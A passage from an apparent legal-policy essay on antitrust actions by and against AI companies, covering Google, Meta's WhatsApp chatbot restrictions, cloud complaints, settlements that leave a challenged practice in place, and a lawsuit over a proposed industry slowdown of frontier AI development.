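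Mehta dismissed similar suits by Chegg and Penske Media on September 30, 2026. The companies said they had to let Google use their work in AI or risk becoming less visible in search (PYMNTS, *US Judge Dismisses Publisher Antitrust Cases Against Google Over AI Search*, 2026). They argued that publishers and Google had in effect agreed to trade content for traffic. Mehta wrote that "an expectation is not an agreement" (quoted in Abu-Fadel, *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews*, 2026). He was not "unsympathetic" to publishers, but thought antitrust law could not take the place of legislation. Both companies can appeal.

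Penske, which owns Rolling Stone and Variety, is a publisher. Chegg is harder to classify because it sells answers to students' questions, so AI Overviews competes with it directly. But the claim that failed was about content Chegg supplied to Google. A company in Chegg's position might do better to argue that Google shut it out of the market for study help, though it would first have to define that market and estimate Google's share.

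Regulators abroad have done more about the same complaint. In December 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether Google imposes unfair terms on publishers whose work it uses for AI. The next month the UK's CMA proposed a rule that would let publishers keep their work out of AI Overviews without leaving Google's search results. The newspapers had asked Judge Mehta for almost the same rule.

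### Microsoft and Nvidia

No US government case has yet given rivals a similar judgment about compute. The FTC began a broad investigation of Microsoft in late 2024 that covers cloud computing, software licensing and AI, and by early 2026 it was questioning Microsoft's competitors. Press reports in 2024 said that the Justice Department was examining whether Nvidia penalised customers who also bought other companies' chips. Neither inquiry had led to a public complaint by early December 2026. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that federal enforcers' remaining monopolisation trials are against Amazon and Apple, and counts three failed attempts to break up large technology companies.

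Rivals should not rely too much on the FTC's inquiry, because a cloud company that lost OpenAI's business to Microsoft could run out of time to sue while the agency is still investigating. Congress has also barred courts from treating findings the FTC makes in its own tribunal as conclusive, so rivals would benefit more if the FTC sued in federal court.

### Meta's limits on other companies' chatbots

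The quickest official action on AI has come from Europe. In October 2025 Meta changed its terms to keep general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT off WhatsApp's business service from January 2026, which would have left its own assistant, Meta AI, as the only one on the app. The complainants included small companies. The Irish Sun's *Meta told to give competing AI chatbots WhatsApp access* lists Agentik and The Interaction Company, which makes the assistant Poke, among the companies involved.

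Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the new terms in December 2025, before they took full effect. The European Commission opened its own investigation the same month, and in February 2026 told Meta it intended to impose interim measures, which are temporary orders that apply during an investigation. Meta offered to let rivals back in for a fee. The Commission found the fee too high for competitors to sustain, and on June 9 it ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days. The Straits Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026) describes the order as the first of its kind since 2019.

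Chan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, reports that the order lasts until the investigation ends or June 2029, whichever comes first, and that Meta could be fined up to 10 percent of its annual revenue if it disobeys. Meta said it would appeal and complained that OpenAI and other very large companies would get a paid product for free. According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that chatbots did not need WhatsApp and that they strained its systems.

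A small chatbot maker would have had more trouble getting a preliminary injunction from an American judge, because it would have had to show irreparable harm to itself and post a bond. The Commission must make a preliminary finding that the company broke the law and show an urgent risk of serious, irreparable damage to competition, but the complainant posts no bond. European law also gives dominant companies wider duties to deal with competitors. In the United States, Meta would have argued that it was free to choose its business partners, although it had previously given these companies access, much as the ski company in *Aspen Skiing* had once cooperated with its rival.

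The drawback is that a rival can't demand interim measures from the Commission, which decides for itself whether to impose them. It used them only once in the twenty years before the WhatsApp case.

### Cloud complaints

Complaints about cloud computing have moved more slowly, and complainants have withdrawn some of the most important ones. In November 2022 CISPE, a trade group of European cloud companies, complained to the Commission that Microsoft made its software more expensive or harder to use on other companies' clouds. Microsoft settled in July 2024. It reportedly paid the group about €20 million and promised to develop a product that would let members offer Microsoft's software on better terms. CISPE then withdrew its complaint. The deal did not cover Google or Amazon, although Amazon was a member.

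Google filed its own complaint in September 2024 and withdrew it in November 2025, days after the Commission began looking into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services needed stricter regulation. A complaint, like a lawsuit, can end in a private deal. The authority may continue without the complainant, but it loses a willing source of evidence.

The CMA did not depend on a single complainant. After a 21-month investigation, its independent panel concluded in July 2025 that competition in British cloud services was not working well. Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 percent of customer spending, and fewer than 1 percent of customers switched provider each year. The panel found that Microsoft's licensing terms put Amazon and Google at a disadvantage. It recommended that the CMA consider Amazon and Microsoft for regulation under a 2024 law on digital markets, but did not order either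 company to change anything.

A US plaintiff could cite these findings to make a complaint more plausible, but they would not bind an American court. The market shares also cover all cloud services in Britain rather than frontier-scale compute.

### The Digital Markets Act

The European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA) aims to avoid long investigations by setting rules in advance. The Commission designates very large companies as "gatekeepers" for particular services, normally where a service has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and the company meets financial thresholds. Gatekeepers must follow a list of rules, including a ban on ranking their own products above competitors' on unfair terms. This ban resembles the non-discrimination rules that Narechania and Sitaraman propose for AI.

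Virtual assistants are one of ten kinds of service that the act covers, but the Commission has not designated any, as Constantin reported. In March 2026, European broadcasters asked it to designate assistants including Siri through a route that doesn't depend on the number of users, which it had used for the iPad's operating system. In its first review of the act, on April 28, the Commission called it "well-suited" to the rise of AI, saw no need to amend it, and did not propose a new category for AI.

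The act can still reach AI through services the Commission has already designated. In January 2026 the Commission began specifying how Google must open Android features to competing AI assistants and share search data, including with chatbot makers. Google has since challenged the EU's data-sharing orders in court, according to a PYMNTS headline. Rules set in advance can save a rival the cost of proving a monopoly, but the regulated company can still go to court.

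### Damages in Europe

European rivals can also sue, but they have less incentive to. Courts award the actual loss plus interest instead of treble damages, the losing side usually pays much of the winner's legal costs, and plaintiffs have less access to the defendant's documents. However, a Commission decision that a company broke competition law binds national courts, so the plaintiff in a follow-on suit has to prove only that the violation caused its loss and how large the loss was.

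The German price-comparison site idealo is the main recent example. In 2017 the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results, and the EU's highest court upheld the fine in 2024. idealo, a direct rival of that service, sued in Berlin in 2019 and eventually asked for €3.3 billion. In November 2025 the court awarded it about €465 million including interest, roughly 14 percent of its claim. A smaller competitor, Producto, won about €107 million. Google said it would appeal.

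These awards came fifteen years after the Commission began investigating. If it rules against Meta, the chatbot makers could bring similar suits, but they would have less to claim because the interim order limited the exclusion to about five months.

### Which route has been faster

The table shows the time to the first important result, counted from the start of the proceeding or from when an authority extended it to cover AI.

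| AI conduct | Who brought the case | Began | Result | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's limits on chatbots in WhatsApp | Italian authority | November 2025 | Temporary order, December 2025 | 1 |
| Meta's limits on chatbots in WhatsApp | European Commission | December 2025 | Temporary order, June 2026 | 6 |
| Google's exclusive deals for Gemini | US Justice Department | October 2020 | Ban, September 2025 | 59 |
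| Microsoft's exclusivity over OpenAI's compute | ChatGPT subscribers | October 2025 | Antitrust claim dismissed, September 2026 | 11 |
| ChatGPT's place on the iPhone | Musk's companies | August 2025 | Secret settlement with Apple, September 2026 | 13 |
| Google's AI Overviews | Chegg | February 2025 | Dismissed, September 2026 | 19 |

Regulators have done more than private plaintiffs so far, since all three orders that helped AI rivals came from public cases. The Gemini ban took 59 months only because it grew out of a case that began before Gemini existed. It came eight months after Google started paying Samsung to install the app. But the table leaves out inquiries with no result, such as the FTC's investigation of Microsoft, and the two quickest orders depended on powers that European authorities rarely use.

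For a developer that has just lost access to an important service in Europe, complaining to a regulator before suing is therefore the better choice. Private suits add most when an authority has declined to act, lost its own case or settled for terms that leave some competitors out. In the best example, Epic took Google to trial over app stores after US states had settled, and won the verdict that led to competing app stores inside Google Play.

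## Whether rivals' interests match the public's

Epic won an order that opened Google Play to every competing app store, then tried to trade away part of that order in a settlement with Google. Epic's interests matched the public's only while an open market was the best outcome Epic could get.

How well a rival's interests match the public's when it sues depends on the complaint. An independent cloud company that sues to end an exclusive contract wants to bid for the customer, who benefits from having another bidder. A developer that sues because a hyperscaler sells its own models at low prices would gain if prices rose, and the antitrust injury rule normally bars its suit. Other claims fall in between. If Musk's companies had forced Apple to put Grok beside ChatGPT in Siri, iPhone users would have had two chatbots to choose from, but other developers would still have been shut out, and xAI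 would have had no reason to help them get in.

### Why a rival may settle and leave the practice alone

Suppose a hyperscaler's exclusive contracts add $100 million a year to its profits and cost each of five smaller competitors $15 million a year. If one competitor sues, an order ending the contracts would be worth $15 million a year to the plaintiff and cost the hyperscaler $100 million a year. Both would be better off with a settlement that pays the plaintiff any yearly amount between those two sums. The hyperscaler could pay all five competitors $15 million each and still keep $25 million a year, while its customers kept paying higher prices. With seven competitors, the same payments would total $105 million, more than the contracts earn.

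The example assumes that the plaintiff is certain to win. A real plaintiff would accept less because it might lose, but it would still value the order only by its own gains. The hyperscaler can also offer guaranteed chip capacity, which a developer would probably prefer to cash during a shortage. That could leave other small developers with even fewer chips than before.

In most private suits, the two sides can end the case by signing a short notice, without a judge's approval and without disclosing the terms. By contrast, when the Justice Department settles a civil antitrust case, the Tunney Act of 1974 requires it to publish the proposed decree, explain the expected effect on competition and take public comments for 60 days. A judge then decides whether the decree is in the public interest.

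Judges rarely reject the Justice Department's antitrust settlements. In 1995 Judge Stanley Sporkin rejected the department's proposed decree with Microsoft as too weak, but the appeals court in Washington, D.C. reversed him, partly because he had faulted the department for claims it never brought. Competitors can still see the proposed terms and object to them. Judges also review class-action settlements, but they ask whether the terms are fair to the class, not whether they improve the market.

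Since 2003, Congress has required drug companies to send many of their patent settlements to the FTC and the Justice Department, because makers of brand-name drugs were paying generic competitors to stay off the market. No similar rule covers AI companies. In FTC v. Actavis (2013), the Supreme Court held that a payment of this kind can itself violate antitrust law. A hyperscaler would therefore take a serious risk by paying a developer to stop competing, but not by paying it for past losses.

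The known settlements mostly fit this pattern:

| Settlement | What the rival received | What other competitors received |
|---|---|---|
| Control Data and IBM, 1973 | About $100 million in payments and contracts, and an IBM subsidiary | Six years without IBM in one line of business |
| Be and Microsoft, 2003 | $23.25 million | Nothing |
| American Express and Discover with Visa and Mastercard, 2007–2008 | About $6.8 billion | Nothing new |
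| AMD and Intel, 2009 | $1.25 billion, patent licences and promises about Intel's conduct | Perhaps some benefit from the promises |
| CISPE and Microsoft, 2024 | About €20 million and better software terms for members | Nothing for clouds outside the group |
| Epic and Google, 2025–2026 | A partnership and lower fees | Lower fees, but weaker rights for competing app stores if the judge had agreed |
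| Musk's companies and Apple, 2026 | Secret | Unknown |

Be, a small company whose operating system competed with Windows, said that Microsoft's licences kept computer makers from offering both systems on one machine. It had already sold its technology by the time it settled. American Express and Discover sued after the government had ended the card networks' ban on banks issuing their cards, so they had little to ask for except money.

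A judge could block only one of these deals, the one between Epic and Google, because it would have changed an injunction he had already issued. The other rivals settled before winning an order, when no judge could block the deal, so a defendant that fears an injunction has good reason to settle before trial. Other competitors can still sue over the same conduct, and the payment may encourage them to. But they have to start discovery again, because protective orders usually require the first plaintiff's lawyers to return or destroy the documents they collected.

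Supporters of private suits reply that the rules filter out bad ones. The antitrust injury rule blocks complaints about low prices, and a plaintiff that loses cannot recover its legal fees. Lawyers who work for a share of the winnings avoid weak claims. Fee recovery for winning plaintiffs also lets a rival afford a suit that seeks only an injunction, and an injunction can help the whole market.

These filters are a good answer to the fear that rivals will flood the courts with bad claims. They do much less to address the worry about settlements, because they affect which cases begin and survive, not how they end. Fee recovery may even make the settlement problem worse. In *Buckhannon* (2001), the Supreme Court held that a private settlement doesn't normally entitle a plaintiff to fees under laws that award them to the winning side. A rival that settles an antitrust case would therefore probably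 have to negotiate its fees as part of the deal, and the defendant can offer to pay them in return for being allowed to continue the challenged practice.

### Safety rules that exclude a competitor

A smaller rival's suit can also serve the public by stopping larger companies from using safety rules to keep the rival out of the market. Antitrust law generally lets competitors write safety standards together, and courts judge those standards under the rule of reason because buyers benefit from products they can trust. Two Supreme Court cases show how companies have abused this freedom.

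American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel (1982) arose from a boiler safety code that the society (ASME) writes and most states have made part of their law. Hydrolevel was a small maker of devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. Its version worked after a short delay, and in 1971 the company won a large customer from McDonnell & Miller, which dominated the market. A McDonnell & Miller vice president was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and his colleagues met the chairman and planned a letter asking ASME whether a device with a delay complied. The chairman wrote a reply without consulting the rest of the subcommittee, and it implied that such devices were unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salespeople then showed the reply to customers.

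Hydrolevel settled with the companies that employed the two men and took ASME to trial. The Supreme Court held ASME liable, although ASME had not known about the scheme or profited from it. The justices reasoned that an association with so much influence over an industry is best placed to prevent its own committees from misusing that influence.

Allied Tube v. Indian Head (1988) concerned plastic pipe for electrical wiring. A panel of the National Fire Protection Association had approved a proposal to allow the pipe in the association's electrical code, which many states and cities adopt as law. Makers of steel pipe, led by Allied Tube, recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at its 1980 meeting. Many knew nothing about electrical safety, and organisers directed them with walkie-talkies and hand signals. The proposal lost by 394 to 390. A jury awarded Indian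 Head, which made plastic pipe, $3.8 million before trebling. Allied Tube argued that it was only trying to influence legislation, which antitrust law allows, but the Supreme Court rejected this defence because the association was a private body whose members had an economic interest in the result.

Frontier developers now propose to write their own safety standards. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for outside evaluators to work inside every frontier company with nearly the same access as employees. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of "unchecked AI progress".

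A shared standard can burden a small company more than a large one even if nobody intends it to. If the evaluators cost $20 million a year per company, Anthropic's recent revenue would cover that in less than three hours, but a developer with $100 million in yearly sales would spend a fifth of its revenue. The expense alone would not give the developer an antitrust claim. It would have a stronger case if the leaders had written the requirements around their own methods and large customers or cloud companies refused to deal with developers that did not meet them.

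### Whether fear of suits deters cooperation

Antitrust law can also discourage companies from cooperating in good faith. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that joint testing, shared information and pooled resources could reduce catastrophic risks, but that companies may avoid them for fear of antitrust scrutiny.

The problem is most acute for an agreement to pause. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts condemn some agreements between competitors without weighing their harms and benefits, and that limits on output are a classic example. A promise by several developers to stop training or releasing models looks very much like a limit on output.

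Felstead applies this to a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it, and other developers then pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. The risk is higher if each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, because one company's failed test still stops another company's work. A formal agreement among the developers carries the most legal risk. Verifying that developers have paused and penalizing those that haven't make the scheme more effective, but these measures are also the best evidence of an unlawful agreement.

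Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to consider safety. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault" on the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition is good for buyers. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI because the potential harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders, but doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years testing this in court.

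Less ambitious cooperation carries less legal risk. A 1984 law on joint research, which Congress later extended to joint production and standards bodies, guarantees that courts will judge such work under the rule of reason. Ventures that notify the government in advance face actual damages instead of treble damages, and a defendant can recover its fees from a plaintiff that sued frivolously. This protection fits shared research on testing models much better than a joint promise to slow down. Evan Miller, who works in private practice, writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

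### The subscribers' suit over a slowdown

Amodei published his essay on September 12, 2026, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day. The essay led four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini to sue the four companies in federal court in Northern California on September 18. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would require, making the subscriptions less valuable.

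The plaintiffs in Buist v. Anthropic are suing under section 1 of the Sherman Act and seeking treble damages and an injunction. Unusually, every fact they cite comes from an executive's public statement or a press report (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Their lawyers describe an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

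The waiver request is central to the plaintiffs' argument. Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman answered that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption. Stan reports that a day later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat the request as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without a waiver as proof of intent.

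Lehane's statement is the strongest of these statements because it describes work the companies had done together. But they may have been comparing safety tests rather than agreeing on how fast to develop models. The other statements are weaker because a chief executive can praise a proposal without promising to follow it, and Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". A proposal that nobody accepts is only an invitation to collude, which the FTC can challenge but private plaintiffs generally cannot.

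Unlike the plaintiffs who sued Microsoft in the Bryant case, these subscribers bought from the companies they accuse, so the rule in *Illinois Brick* should not stop them from claiming damages. But the amount would be very hard to prove, because they would have to put a price on improvements that never happened, and every new model released since September gives the defendants another example of continued progress. As of early October, no judge had certified the class (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*).

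### The waiver and the case for guidance

The Trump administration reacted coldly to the waiver request. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving what he called a personal opinion, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an antitrust exemption. He thought they were asking for barriers that would protect them from new competitors. Godoy (2026), reporting for Reuters in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, notes that he did not name Anthropic. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports the same accusation from the administration. Law360 describes the exemption the companies sought as broad, while Amodei had called his waiver narrow. Huamani reports that Senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would agree to one.

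Critics of large technology companies were just as hostile. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Other officials were more open to cooperation. A senior American official wanted to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow the release of new capabilities needed special protection from antitrust law. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan they have described. One preferred rules set in advance by a regulator. Another, citing *Professional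 Engineers*, objected to any approach that would let officials excuse harm to competition because of benefits to safety. One respondent warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety, a practice that harmed Hydrolevel.

The agencies were already working on new guidance. They withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) notes that those guidelines dated from 2000. Felstead had proposed in Lawfare that new guidance promise rule-of-reason treatment for good-faith safety research.

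But guidance would not have prevented the Buist suit. A review letter tells companies what the Justice Department plans to do, but it does not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general. Only Congress could remove the threat of private suits, by passing either an exemption or a law that requires developers to slow down at certain thresholds. Felstead prefers the second, since companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) moved in this direction in November by proposing principles for legislation. The companies can lobby for such a law together without antitrust risk, and the Buist plaintiffs say they have no objection to that.

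### Could a smaller rival bring the same claim?

The Buist plaintiffs are customers, and a competing developer would have much more trouble making the same claim. If the leaders did slow down, a smaller developer would have a chance to catch up. The Supreme Court explained in *Matsushita* that American television makers could not recover damages for a conspiracy to charge high prices, because competitors outside a conspiracy gain when its members raise their prices. Likewise, an agreement to improve more slowly might harm the public, but a rival would have no antitrust injury.

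The rival's position changes if the agreement shuts it out. For example, the leaders might persuade the hyperscalers to refuse large clusters to any developer that had not signed. The smaller developer would then lose supply, much as Hydrolevel lost customers, and could sue over the boycott. A developer that joined the agreement under pressure and then had to delay a better model might also have a claim.

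Application makers can sue more directly because many of them buy from the developers they compete with. A company whose coding assistant runs on Claude could sue as a buyer and claim that a slowdown had left it with a worse model for the same price. It could probably measure its loss better than a subscriber by comparing sales before and after a delayed release. But like most application makers, it would be suing a supplier it needs.

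Musk's position shows how quickly a rival's interests can change. SpaceXAI was still suing OpenAI in Texas, alleging that it had shut Grok out of the market, when the Buist plaintiffs named both companies as defendants in a case about cooperating too closely.

### Whether more competitors make AI safer

A successful suit by a smaller developer could bring another competitor closer to the frontier. Whether the public should want that depends partly on an unresolved dispute about safety.

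Supporters of competition argue that it spreads power. Law360 reported that Europe's top antitrust enforcer told a conference that competition between AI companies reduces risk, though the official was also worried about the need to regulate them. If only one developer has a model capable of some important task, that developer's mistakes affect everyone who relies on the model, and a government that objects to the developer's conduct has no other supplier. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that the commercial race is dangerous but does not want the company winning it to set the pace.

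Those who worry about racing predict instead that competition will make AI more dangerous. Amodei argues that a commercially driven race to the bottom makes the risks from AI worse. Felstead cites work by Amanda Askell and colleagues that describes this as a collective action problem, in which every developer would be better off if all were careful but each expects to gain by cutting corners. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a model in which adding more teams can increase the danger, especially when taking risks helps a team win more than skill does.

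Adding frontier developers can raise the chance of a serious accident even if none of them cuts corners. Suppose each developer has a 2 percent chance of a serious accident in a given year, independent of the others. The chance of at least one accident is then about 6 percent with three developers (1 – 0.98³) and about 11 percent with six. If the extra competition also made each developer less careful and raised its own chance to 3 percent, the total for six would be about 17 percent. This calculation treats all accidents as equally harmful, but an accident at a company that runs most of the world's AI systems could do far more damage than one at a company that runs a sixth of them. It also leaves out the danger that a single dominant company might deliberately misuse its power.

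The two sides therefore worry about different harms, and the balance between them depends on the kind of suit. A developer that wins access to a frontier-scale cluster adds a competitor to the race. An independent cloud company that breaks an exclusive contract might also speed up the race by making compute cheaper for everyone. An application maker that wins a place in a cloud catalogue usually runs on existing models, so it spreads economic power without adding a frontier developer. Concern about racing is a much weaker reason to oppose suits over distribution than suits over compute.

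A judge in any of these cases would probably refuse to weigh the danger of an AI race. If the hyperscalers agreed to rent their largest clusters only to a few careful developers, they could not easily defend the agreement by arguing that fewer competitors are safer. The Supreme Court rejected a very similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), where the engineers claimed that competitive bidding would endanger the public. One hyperscaler acting alone could still turn away a developer with poor security.
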